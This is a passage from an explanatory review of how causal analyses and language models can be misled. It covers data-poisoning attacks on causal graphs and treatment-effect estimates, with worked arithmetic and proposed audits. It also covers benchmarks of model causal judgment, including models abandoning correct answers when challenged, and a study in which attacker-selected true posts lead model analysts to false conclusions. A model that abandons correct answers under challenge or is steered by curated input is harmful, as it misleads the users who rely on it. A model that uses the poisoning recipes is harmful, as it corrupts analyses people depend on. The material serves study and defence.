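- three simulated variables with 1,000 records, where the attacker hid 27% of all entries;
- six simulated variables with 50,000 records, where 70% of the records lost both of the targeted entries;
- 853 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells, a standard test set known as Sachs, where the attacker hid 13.9% of all entries.

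As a control, they hid the same amount of data at random. The table shows how often the targeted arrow was missing from the resulting graph, first with the attack and then with random gaps. MissDAG searches for the best-fitting graph, with several possible starting points, and MissPC adapts the PC algorithm to incomplete data. The other two methods fill each gap with the column's average, then one applies PC and the other applies NOTEARS, which also searches for the best-fitting graph.

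| Method | Three variables | Six variables | Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MissDAG | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0–100% | 70–95% / 15–50% |
| MissPC | 100% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Averages, then NOTEARS | 100% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 100% / 45% |
| Averages, then PC | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 65% |

The three-variable result is the clearest because random gaps never removed the arrow, so the attack's success came from which entries were missing, not how many. With six variables, random gaps alone often removed the arrow from MissDAG's graph, and the attack rarely or never worked against the two methods based on PC. The attacker had aimed to weaken the arrow rather than remove it. The weakened arrow was below the cutoff that NOTEARS uses, but a test on thousands of complete records can still detect an arrow that weak.

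On the Sachs data, the MissPC result does not show whether the attack works, because randomly placed missing values did just as well. Koyuncu and colleagues used a graph from NOTEARS as their reference, and they suspect that PC-based methods do not arrive at that graph. MissDAG's graphs also differed from the reference by about three or four edges on average, although the attacker wanted to change only one. None of the three experiments tested adding or reversing an edge.

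### Arrows that depend on the units

NOTEARS optimizes over all possible arrows at once and returns the graph without cycles that predicts the variables with the smallest squared error. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the units of measurement can determine which way the arrows in that graph point.

Suppose that A has a variance of 1 and causes B, which equals A plus independent noise that also has a variance of 1. The variance of B is then 2. The error of a two-variable graph is the variance of the supposed cause plus the variance that remains in the supposed effect after predicting it from the cause:

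- for A → B, the error is 1 + 1 = 2;
- for B → A, it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

The first error is smaller, so the method draws the correct arrow. But if somebody converts the values of A from metres to feet, the variance of A is multiplied by about 10.8. The error is now 10.8 + 1 = 11.8 for A → B and 2 + 5.4 = 7.4 for B → A, so the arrow reverses. In general, minimising squared error makes the arrow run from the variable with lower variance to the one with higher variance.

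This rule suits the simulated data on which researchers compare such methods. Each simulated variable is typically a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. Reisach and colleagues measured how closely the order of the variances matches the causal order on a scale from 0 to 1, and their simulated linear graphs averaged above 0.94. They also built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it. This method matched the best published results on these benchmarks.

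Scale was therefore a shortcut in the benchmarks themselves. When the researchers standardised the data, giving every variable the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar method called GOLEM no longer recovered the true graph. In the two-variable example, both directions then have an error of 1.5, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. Even after standardising, the way researchers generate the data leaves a pattern in the covariances that a method could exploit.

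Real variables need not follow the rule even when they are measured in the same unit. Standing further from a dartboard makes a player less accurate, but the player's distance from the board may vary more than the distance by which the darts miss.

Reisach and colleagues considered accidental choices of unit, but an attacker could change units deliberately. Rescaling one column falsifies no record and leaves every correlation unchanged. Correlation-based versions of the PC algorithm are therefore immune to this attack. DirectLiNGAM is also immune, because its designers made it independent of scale. An analyst who uses a scale-sensitive method can at least rerun it in different units and distrust any arrow that changes direction.

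### Two records that flip a treatment effect

A treatment-effect program does not search for a graph. The analyst decides which confounders to adjust for, and the program estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did. A widely used method, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), gives each record a score and averages the scores:

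$$\varphi = \Delta(X) + \begin{cases} \dfrac{Y - \mu_1(X)}{e(X)} & \text{for a treated person} \\ -\dfrac{Y - \mu_0(X)}{1 - e(X)} & \text{for an untreated person} \end{cases}$$

Here X stands for the measured confounders and Y for the outcome. One fitted model estimates e(X), the probability that a person with confounders X gets the treatment. Two others predict that person's outcome with the treatment, μ₁(X), and without it, μ₀(X). The first part of the score, Δ(X) = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X), is the predicted effect, and the rest corrects for prediction errors. If a treated person's probability of treatment was 2%, the method multiplies that person's prediction error by 50, because they represent 50 similar people.

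Suppose 500 records give an estimate of 0.5. An attacker appends a treated person with a treatment probability of 0.02, a predicted effect of 0.5 and an outcome 3 below the prediction. The score is 0.5 − 3/0.02 = −149.5, and the estimate falls to

$$\frac{500 \times 0.5 - 149.5}{501} = 0.20$$

A second record like this lowers the estimated effect to −0.10, so the treatment appears harmful. If the treatment probability had been 0.5, each record would have scored only −5.5, and the attacker would have needed 46 of them.

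This calculation holds the fitted models fixed. A real analysis would usually refit them, which can weaken the attack. Refitting with the added records raises the estimated probability of treatment for people of this kind and lowers their predicted outcome, so both the weight and the prediction error shrink. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, tested this on simulated data from two sites with a true effect of 0.5. The estimate turned negative after two added records when the models were held fixed, but only after four when Kim reran the whole analysis.

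### Auditing an estimate before anyone attacks it

Kim proposes that analysts calculate in advance how far an attacker could move their estimate. The analyst lists the records that would pass the usual checks and sets limits on how many could come from one patient profile, contributor, site and network. If the original file has n records and an estimate ψ, adding k records with the models held fixed moves the estimate by

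$$\frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\varphi_j - \psi)$$

The audit sorts the candidates by how far their scores lie from ψ in the harmful direction and then accepts each one that stays within the limits. Kim proved that this procedure finds the worst case for every number of added records. The proof requires the limits to nest inside one another, so it doesn't cover a contributor who submits records through several sites.

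A second calculation accounts for refitting by estimating how each candidate record would also change the fitted models. This reduced the prediction error by 30% in tests with one added record. The approximation becomes less reliable as the attack grows, so Kim uses it to choose records and then reruns the full analysis with them.

His main simulations had 1,500 records each and a true effect of 0.5. The attacker could add 15 records, or 1%. Each candidate record copied a real record's confounders and had an outcome near the edge of the normal range for its treatment group. The table shows how far the refitted estimate typically fell. Overlap is good when most kinds of people have a fair chance both of getting the treatment and of not getting it.

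| Fitted models | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Wrong outcome model | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Wrong treatment model | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| All correct, random records added | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

When the treated and untreated groups overlapped poorly, 15 chosen records moved the estimate by more than three times the true effect, while 15 random records left it practically unchanged. A test that adds random errors to the data would therefore greatly underestimate the damage an attacker could do.

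Checking for duplicates would not have stopped the strongest attacks, which were spread over many profiles. At a budget of 0.5% with moderate overlap, repeating the single worst record worked slightly better than spreading the attack. At 5%, however, repetition moved the estimate by 0.247, while spreading moved it by 0.507. Refitted models adapt more easily to many copies of one unusual person than to many different unusual people.

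Kim also audited a well-known American health dataset of 1,566 participants, used to estimate how quitting smoking affects weight. The original estimate was a gain of 3.40 kg over ten years, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records, or 1%, could lower it by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors in either direction. Adding 5% reduced the estimate to about 0.04 kg but did not make it negative. An attacker could therefore exaggerate or shrink this effect with relatively few records, but would need dozens of suitable ones to bring the estimate near zero.

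All of these figures depend on the list of candidate records. A real attack could be stronger if the attacker invented records for kinds of people who are not in the data, and would be weaker if the attacker did not know the fitted models. The audit also cannot detect whether someone has already tampered with the data.

### What the usual checks assume

AIPW is doubly robust, meaning that as the sample grows, its estimate converges on the true effect if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct. This guarantee assumes that the records come from the population under study. In Kim's simulations, the attack worked even when both models were correct. The inverse weighting that lets a correct treatment model compensate for a wrong outcome model also gives a single unusual record its large influence.

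Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding addresses a different weakness. It keeps the records fixed and estimates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain the result. Poisoning can produce a wrong answer even when the analyst has measured every confounder, because some of the records are there to mislead. Kim's audit takes the list of confounders as given and varies the records. An estimate can pass either check and fail the other, so a high-stakes study may need both.

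Standard errors and confidence intervals don't account for an attacker's changes to the data. They describe how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another, and an attacker's records are not a random sample. Randomised trials are also vulnerable, because assigning the treatment at random removes confounding but does not stop someone from tampering with the results afterwards.

### Deleting and copying records in a trial

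Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, attacked the data from such a trial. The trial had randomly offered microcredit, or small loans, to some of 16,560 businesses in Mexico. Their target was a Bayesian analysis, which combines a prior distribution over the unknown quantities with the data to produce a posterior distribution. The attacker gives each record a whole-number weight w, where 0 deletes the record, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it:

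$$\text{posterior}_w(\theta) \propto \text{prior}(\theta) \times \prod_i p(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

The attacker specifies a posterior that would support the desired conclusion, then searches for the few changes that bring the actual posterior closest to it.

With the original data, the estimated effect of microcredit on profit was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval narrowly included zero, so the analysis gave no good reason to expand the programme. After at most 20 deletions and duplications, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. The altered data suggested a benefit, although the new interval barely excluded zero.

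A rough calculation suggests how manipulating 20 of 16,560 records could do this. If the two groups were about equal in size, raising the difference between their average profits by 11 required changing one group's total by about 91,000, or 4,550 per manipulated record. The width of the new interval implies that profits had a standard deviation of about 200, so the attack must have relied on businesses with extreme profits or losses. The analysis assumed normally distributed errors, which gives extreme values great influence. A model that gave them less influence would probably have been harder to manipulate.

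The researchers' attacks on other data needed a larger share of the records. In a study of 404 house prices, about 30 deletions and duplications cut the estimated value of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimate for the age of the house hardly changed, so an analyst who looked only at the other results would have noticed little wrong.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) extended the method to attackers who care only about one number or one decision. One example used measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes in Minnesota. An imagined regulator had to decide whether a new home in Lake County needed work costing 2,000. The expected health cost of doing nothing was 2,188, so the work was worthwhile. Deleting the data for seven homes, all in other counties, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed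 the decision. These deletions affected the Lake County estimate because the model pools information across counties.

The researchers chose Lake County because the decision there was close. Other conclusions were harder to change. In a survey of soil along the river Meuse, they had to delete 20 of 152 samples to nearly eliminate an estimated link between frequent flooding and zinc pollution.

### Proposed safeguards

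The most direct safeguard for treatment-effect estimates is to cap the weights. With a cap of 5 in the example of 500 records, each added record would score −14.5 instead of −149.5, and the attacker would need 18 records instead of two to make the estimate negative. In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and a 2% budget, a cap of 3 reduced the typical error under attack from 1.369 to 0.225. It also slightly improved the estimate when there was no attack, but the outcome model in those simulations was correct. When that model is wrong, the weights correct for its errors, so capping them can introduce bias. In the smoking data, a cap of 5 barely changed the original estimate, and an attacker with 16 records could still move it by more than 1.1 kg.

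Limits on contributors helped less. Kim simulated a network of eight sites with 20 contributors each and an attacker who wanted to add 80 records to 1,600. Capping added records at one per contributor, four per site and 32 in total reduced the shift in the refitted estimate only from 0.605 to 0.552. The first few dozen well-chosen records evidently caused most of that shift. The limits did stop any one site from dominating the attack, which could make the attack harder to organise.

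Kim also derived an upper limit on how far any attack within the budget could move a refitted estimate. The limit held in all 750 tests, but it was typically at least 10,000 times larger than the actual movement, so it would rarely show that an estimate is safe from attack.

For causal graphs, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* proposes two layers of checks on incoming data. The first flags any input that would change the learned graph. The second looks for observations that conflict with the original model, to catch attackers who spread their records over a long period. Both layers need a trustworthy original model, and they may also flag legitimate data that would correct a mistake in the graph.

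Deletions are harder to detect than additions because there is no false record to find. Carreau and colleagues note that removing duplicates may discard genuine records, and that an attacker can succeed with deletions alone. Digital signatures on individual records do not reveal deletions, but a signed count of the records from each source would. Koyuncu and colleagues mention using independent data to check a learned model, but their attacker anticipates this by choosing the false model closest to the true one.

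Naveiro and colleagues suggest using their attack software to audit decisions, since the smallest successful attack on a decision measures how fragile it is. They add that existing Bayesian defences, which model the attacker, deal with tampering at prediction time, and that nobody has yet extended them to poisoned data.

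## Tests of how language models judge cause and effect, and how they can be misled

People also ask language models causal questions, usually without providing a table of data. A patient might ask whether a pill works, or an engineer might ask why a server failed. A model can answer many such questions correctly without weighing any evidence, because ordinary writing describes causes and effects in predictable patterns. These patterns are shortcuts, like the grass that an image classifier uses to recognize cows.

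### Three cues that can replace inference

One cue is the order in which events are mentioned. Writers often name the cause first, as in "heavy rain flooded the valley", so a model that assumes the first event is the cause will often be right, but it will be wrong about "the valley flooded after heavy rain".

Order in time is another cue, because a cause comes before its effect. But many things that come before an event don't cause it. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm.

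Models can also rely on familiar pairs of events. Smoking and lung cancer appear together in so many texts that a model can link them without using the passage it was given, even if that passage describes a patient whose cancer had another cause.

The later tests build on *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that study as finding that models infer causal relations from information about time and place but fail with counterfactual cues. These are statements about what would have happened otherwise, such as "without the rain, the valley would have stayed dry", and they bear on causation much more directly than the order of events does.

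*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify the direction of a causal relation. The study started with 276 cause-effect pairs that experts had extracted from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X. Nine models filled in the steps between each cause and its effect, for example by placing "excessive rainfall" between "climate change" and "flooding". This produced 16,230 chains with 83,688 links.

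The models then answered yes-or-no questions about their own links and confirmed most of them. When the researchers swapped the two events, asking for example whether flooding causes excessive rainfall, the models still said "yes" about half the time. A model that relied on familiar pairs would behave like this, because swapping the events leaves the pair unchanged.

Some of the reversed links are true, though. Pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees can lead to soil erosion that pollutes water. Melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight, so more ice melts. The real error rate is therefore below one half, but the experiment doesn't show how far below.

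The researchers also asked each question in the active and the passive voice, such as "Does rainfall cause flooding?" and "Is flooding caused by rainfall?" The two wordings mean the same thing but name the events in opposite order. Two measures, each running from 0 to 1, tracked how much a model's answers to the two wordings disagreed. The models scored between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in the original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links. Allein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models' reliance on word position.

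If that explanation is right, a model that takes the first-named event for the cause should say "yes" more often to "Does flooding cause rainfall?" than to "Is rainfall caused by flooding?". The two measures count disagreements but don't record which wording got the "yes", so they show that the answers are unstable but not that position is the reason. Reversed links are also more doubtful, so any change of wording might flip more answers about them. Each model answered each question only once, so random variation may also explain some of the disagreement.

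People also found these chains hard to judge. Ten communication students assessed 36 chains written by OpenAI's o1. The models had tended to accept half of them and reject the other half. The students accepted 27. They disagreed with the models about half of the chains, as expected if the two sets of judgements were unrelated. The students also agreed poorly with one another, so their verdicts are a weak standard for scoring the models.

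### Sixty recoveries and no effect

A clearer test gives the model data with a known pattern. Suppose 80 patients take a drug and 60 of them recover, while 20 patients don't take it and 15 of them recover. The difference in recovery rates is

$$\Delta P = \frac{60}{80} - \frac{15}{20} = 0.75 - 0.75 = 0$$

Sixty patients in the data took the drug and got better, and each looks like a confirmation that it works. If only 20 patients had taken the drug and 80 had not, with the same recovery rate, there would be 15 apparent confirmations, and the difference in recovery rates between the two groups would still be zero. The number of apparent confirmations depends on how many people took the drug and how many recover anyway.

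In the contingency judgement task, psychologists give a participant data on roughly 20 to 100 patients, usually one patient at a time. The participant then rates a drug's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). When patients recover at the same rate with and without the drug, the expected answer is 0, and psychologists call a higher rating an illusion of causality.

A drug may work even if patients in a study recover at the same rate with and without it. With groups of 80 and 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates extends about 21 percentage points in either direction. This uncertainty could justify a small positive rating, but not a rating of 75.

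Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 lists of patients with equal recovery rates and gave them to three models from 2024. The prompts cast the model as a doctor or medical researcher and asked how effective the treatment was. Each model rated each list ten times:

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

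The researchers' statistical tests reject the hypothesis that the ratings centre on 0, but this was almost certain to happen because a scale that starts at 0 allows errors in only one direction. The size of the ratings is better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini's average was far above 50, which the instructions defined as "quite effective".

Some lists used real pairs, such as paracetamol and fever, so a model could also have learned in training that the treatment works. Other lists used invented names, such as "Glimber medicine" for "Drizzlemorn disorder". The models rated treatments with invented or unspecified names slightly higher, if anything, so familiarity with the treatment doesn't explain the illusion.

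Because all 1,000 lists showed equal recovery rates, the test can't show whether GPT-4o-mini's ratings depend on the data. The model may have rated a useless drug at 75 because it rates drugs much too high, in which case it might rate an effective one at 95, or because it ignores the comparison and would rate both at 75. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme ratings, and they suggest testing other kinds of data and asking models to reason step by step. A model that wrote down the two recovery rates before answering would probably do better.

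### Simulating forwards and explaining backwards

The 2026 version of *TempoBench*, by Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, uses small artificial machines instead of patients or climate arguments, so that every causal question has a provable answer. One example is a program that manages proposed changes to software. Its two daily inputs are whether the tests pass and whether a reviewer approves.

On the first day, both inputs are positive and the change proceeds to review. Both inputs are necessary, because the program would have put the change on hold if either had been negative. On the second day, both inputs are negative and the output is "hold". Neither input is necessary this time, because the program has only one possible move from the review state and would have produced the same output for any inputs.

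The benchmark has two tasks. In the simulation task, a model receives the rules and a series of inputs, and works out the output and next state at each step. In the causal task, it also receives the outputs and must name the smallest set of inputs that was necessary for one of those outputs. Holding those inputs fixed guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and changing those inputs can alter the output.

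The prompts included all the rules and explained how to test for necessity. The table gives the share of steps answered correctly. "Extended" means the model wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Simulation | Causes, all steps | Causes, steps with a necessary input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (extended) | 96.0% | 69.8% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 21.2% | 32.8% |
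| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 3.7% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (extended) | 77.8% | 79.2% | 24.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 4.0% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3% | 6.3% | 21.0% |

The paper's main contrast, 96% for simulation and 32% for causes, comes from DeepSeek R1 alone. The gap is narrower for the other models because they simulate less accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model from 2026 in the tests described here, and newer models have replaced it.

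The two models with extended reasoning score much higher in the middle column, but a model can score well there by always answering that no input was necessary. That was the correct answer for most steps, as on the second day of the software example. Two small models that always gave it scored 78.2% on all steps and 0% on the steps with a necessary input. DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning scored only one point more on all steps, although it got some of the steps with a necessary input right.

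Naming too many inputs accounted for more than 94% of the wrong answers from models without extended reasoning and 75% to 84% of those from models with it.

Part of the gap may come from how much a model has to simulate. To find out which inputs mattered, it has to simulate what would have happened with other inputs. DeepSeek R1 simulated an entire sequence without error 88% of the time. If a causal question required nine such simulations with independent errors, R1 would get all nine right only 32% of the time (0.88⁹). A model could therefore do badly even if it applied the concept of necessity perfectly.

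Holzer and colleagues also hid three-quarters of each machine's rules, and the results suggest that at least some models weren't simulating the alternatives. For DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning, simulation accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but accuracy on steps with a necessary input fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. With extended reasoning, accuracy on those steps hardly changed (from 24.2% to 24.6%). If the models had used the rules to work out alternatives, hiding most of the rules should have hurt them on both tasks.

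The models seem to have used a shortcut instead. A rule might say, for example, that a change proceeds if the tests pass and the reviewer approves. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 copied the whole condition of such a rule on 73.9% of the steps with a necessary input. Copying gives the right answer when every input in the condition was necessary, but otherwise it includes inputs that weren't.

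Presentation also affects accuracy. In a small case study, accuracy fell from seven out of eight to three out of eight when the researchers turned a causal task into a story, even though the story still contained all the information about alternatives. The story gave identical outputs different names, which hid the fact that changing an input made no difference.

### Reciting or reasoning

Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots" that repeat causal knowledge from their training text without working with causal structure. Kıcıman and colleagues were more hopeful that year in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) cites their paper among the surveys that highlight what the models could contribute.

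If models only parroted familiar pairs of cause and effect, they should fail on unfamiliar material. TempoBench's machines are unfamiliar, yet every model simulated at least three-quarters of the steps correctly. Carro and colleagues interpret their results as support for the parrot view, but their models did as well with real drugs as with invented ones, or slightly better. The models may have repeated the way people talk about treatments in general, where a patient who took something and recovered is usually presented as a success.

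High scores on other causal tests should be interpreted with similar care. Holzer and colleagues point out that several benchmarks state the causal graph and the relevant probabilities in the question. A model can then succeed by choosing the right formula and calculating, which is a different skill from deciding what caused what. Training can also change scores. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.5% on one kind of question about indirect effects after fine-tuning on TempoBench and general instructions, compared with 43.9% after fine-tuning on the instructions alone, though the researchers trained each version only once.

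Neither position fully fits the evidence. Models can use unfamiliar causal rules to predict effects from causes, often quite well. They are much weaker at comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which both the drug ratings and the search for necessary inputs require.

### Excessive scepticism and abandoned answers

A model can also reach the right causal judgement and then abandon it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model adopting a user's view instead of giving the answer the evidence supports. The opposite fault is rejecting causal claims that good evidence supports.

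Chang tested five models on short cases written or checked by experts. In some cases the models had to judge whether an association was causal, and in others whether an argument about an intervention was sound. After each answer about an argument, the user expressed doubt and asked the model to think again, even if the answer was correct.

| Model | Valid causal claims accepted | Intervention cases correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct after the challenge |
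|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

All five models rejected at least 96% of the invalid causal claims in the first set, but the two Claude models also rejected many valid ones. A high rejection rate does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that dismissed every claim with "correlation is not causation" would reject all the invalid ones.

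The results show that the reversals came mainly from the request to think again, although Chang's opening summary attributes them to social pressure. In a separate test, the user argued for the flawed conclusion, and most models changed almost none of their answers.

When challenged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned three-quarters of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, though it had only about ten wrong answers. Changing an answer is sensible if the model was unsure of it, but Claude seems to have treated the challenge itself as a sign that it was wrong. GPT-3.5 started with the lowest accuracy and ended with the highest because it changed all of its wrong answers and kept most of its correct ones.

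Chang also reports a "scaling paradox" in counterfactual cases. GPT-4-Turbo correctly rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. Chang attributes this to GPT-5.2 avoiding definite answers and choosing "conditional" 92% of the time.

These figures don't fit together. The confidence intervals for the 20% and the 92% both correspond to 100 cases. If GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" in 92 of them, it gave at most eight definite answers and could not have rejected 20 claims. Another table lists its overall accuracy as 59.5% and its excessive hedging as only 15%. Chang also describes the same failure as paralysis in one place and as accepting invalid claims in another, which are different faults. The paradox may be real, but confirming it would require recounting the answers.

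### False conclusions from true posts

An attacker can exploit a model's readiness to connect events without telling a single lie. Unlike the poisoned documents that attackers add to training data, this attack uses only text that the model reads while doing its job. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, studied it with simulated social media feeds. (They are a different team from the one that planted commands in agents.)

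The attacker has a pool E of true statements and wants the reader to believe a false account H_f instead of the true one, H_r. The problem is to choose and order some of the statements so as to find

$$\vec{S}^* = \underset{\vec{S} \subseteq E}{\arg\max}\; P(H_f \mid \vec{S})$$

subject to two conditions. Every statement in the sequence must be true, and the reader must end up finding the false account more probable than the true one, so that P(H_f | S) > P(H_r | S).

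An attacker can mislead a reader by choosing which true posts to show. Suppose the reader considers a true and a false account equally likely, and treats posts as independent evidence. Of 20 true posts that bear on the question, ten are twice as likely to appear if the false account is right, and the other ten are twice as likely to appear if the true account is right. A reader who sees all 20 stays undecided because the two groups cancel out. If the attacker shows only five from the first group, the odds in favour of the false account become 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

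The reader mistakes a selection of statements for a fair sample. The attacker who withheld photographs of cows without grass relied on the same mistake, as did the one who blanked out entries in signed medical records. If the reader knew that somebody would post those five statements whichever account was right, they would learn nothing from them about which one was.

In Hu and colleagues' version, the attacker uses language models to prepare the posts. One drafts a misleading story from true posts, and another splits it into short posts and arranges them. A third estimates how convincing the result is and checks it against the pool. Accounts the attacker controls then publish the posts.

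The researchers took their material from PHEME, a collection of tweets about news events. They used six events, with 4,950 posts marked as true or as not being rumours, and listed 1,090 false or unverified claims as possible targets. One target was the false claim that a police officer was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. True posts described him on patrol near the building and as the first to confront the attackers. A model that read these posts in sequence concluded that he had died first, although the attackers had already killed journalists inside.

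Fourteen models each played a neutral analyst reading the feed. Each analyst first formed its own conclusions, then said whether it believed the target claim. Five analysts running the same model judged each claim. The average success rate was 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.6% for the six open-weight models. Among the proprietary models, it ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku.

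### What the success rates measure

Hu and colleagues do not report how often the same models accept the same claims without an attack, or after reading true posts chosen at random. Some of the claims are plausible on their own, and some models may tend to say "yes" to any claim. The success rates therefore count every false or unverified belief the models ended up with, including any that the attack did not cause.

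A test on the *Charlie Hebdo* event gives a partial substitute for the missing baseline. The researchers removed parts of the attack and measured the success rate again:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% |
| Without the step that arranges the posts | 69.7% |
| Without repeated criticism and revision | 63.5% |
| One model doing all the work | 26.8% |

The last row suggests that the models didn't just accept whatever claim they were asked about, at least for this event. The complete attack persuaded them about 50 percentage points more often than the single-model version. Arranging the posts contributed only 7.3 points, so the choice and wording of the posts mattered more than their order.

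In another test on the same event, the attack succeeded most often with 11 to 15 posts and less often with fewer than six or more than 15. The researchers suggest that a short series leaves too little to connect and that a long one introduces contradictions. The attack's usual sequences for this event contained about seven posts, fewer than the most successful range.

The published examples also raise doubts about whether the experiment tests causal judgment. The paper describes the attack as planting false causal links, but most of the six example claims concern other facts. One gives the number of hostages in a Sydney café and another gives the minute when an aircraft disappeared from radar, so a model that accepts these false figures hasn't made an error about cause and effect.

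It is also unclear whether every post was true. In the paper's outline of the hostage example, the sequence ends with a confirmed count of 13, which the researchers classify as false. If a post really said that, the attacker was lying outright. A language model enforced the rule that posts must be true, and the paper doesn't report an independent check by people.

### Whether reasoning makes models easier to mislead

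Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because a model that looks harder for connections will find more false ones. Their most direct evidence comes from asking two models to reason step by step about the *Charlie Hebdo* posts, which raised the attack's success rate from 67.8% to 70.9% for one model and from 77.0% to 81.7% for the other.

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The percentages for this event are consistent with about 175 trials per model. With that many trials, the first increase of 3.1 points has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The margin should be even wider, because five analysts judged each claim and their answers were not independent. The starting figure of 77.0% is also questionable, because the main results give 74.9% for that model on this event and 77.0% for a larger model of the same family.

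Comparisons between models cover all six events and are more informative:

| Models, from smaller or older to larger or newer | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4.5 Haiku | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |

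The distilled models are small networks trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. They were easier to mislead than ordinary Qwen models of the same size, by 12.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 4.9 points at 14 billion. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but the two families also differ in other parts of their training, and the distilled models may have lost some of the caution that the ordinary ones learned.

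Among the proprietary models, by contrast, the larger or newer ones were harder to mislead. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that proprietary models have better safety training, but their experiment can't separate that explanation from greater ability. A very small model may fail to connect the posts, while a strong one may notice that they don't establish the claim. If so, the models in between would be the easiest to mislead.

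### Why a second opinion may not help

Hu and colleagues found that consulting several models often failed to catch such errors. They tested a majority vote of five analyst models and a separate judge model that was given both the posts and the analysts' reports. The judge did slightly better than the vote, but both accepted the target claim more than 60% of the time.

Voting helps when voters make independent mistakes and each is usually right. If each of five independent analysts had a 74.4% chance of accepting a false claim, a majority would accept it about 89% of the time. In the experiment, the analysts also read the same selected posts, so adding more analysts brought no new evidence. A judge who could see the posts the attacker left out would have had a better chance of noticing the selection, but the researchers didn't test this.

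## What theory says about telling causes from shortcuts

Even with unlimited records of two variables, a learner may be unable to tell which one causes the other, because the data can be consistent with either direction. Further analysis of the same data adds little in that case.

### Three explanations for one table

Suppose a file records two yes-or-no variables, A and B. Each is "yes" half the time, and they agree in 90% of the records. Three models produce this pattern:

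- A causes B. A is a fair coin toss, and B copies A with probability 90%.
- B causes A. B is a fair coin toss, and A copies B with probability 90%.
- C causes both. C is a fair coin toss that nobody recorded, and A and B each copy it independently with probability 94.7%. They agree if both copy C or both fail to, which has probability 0.947² + 0.053², or about 90%.

In all three cases, both variables are "yes" in 45% of the records, both are "no" in 45%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 5%. Adding records estimates these shares more precisely but does not favour any of the models. Models that produce the same data in this way are observationally equivalent. They differ only once somebody intervenes:

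| True model | Chance that B is "yes" after do(A = yes) | Chance that A is "yes" after do(B = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 90% | 50% |
| B causes A | 50% | 90% |
| C causes both | 50% | 50% |

The problem also arises with more than two variables. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. A learner therefore needs either an experiment or an extra assumption, such as one about the shape of the random noise.

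### Keeping what stays the same

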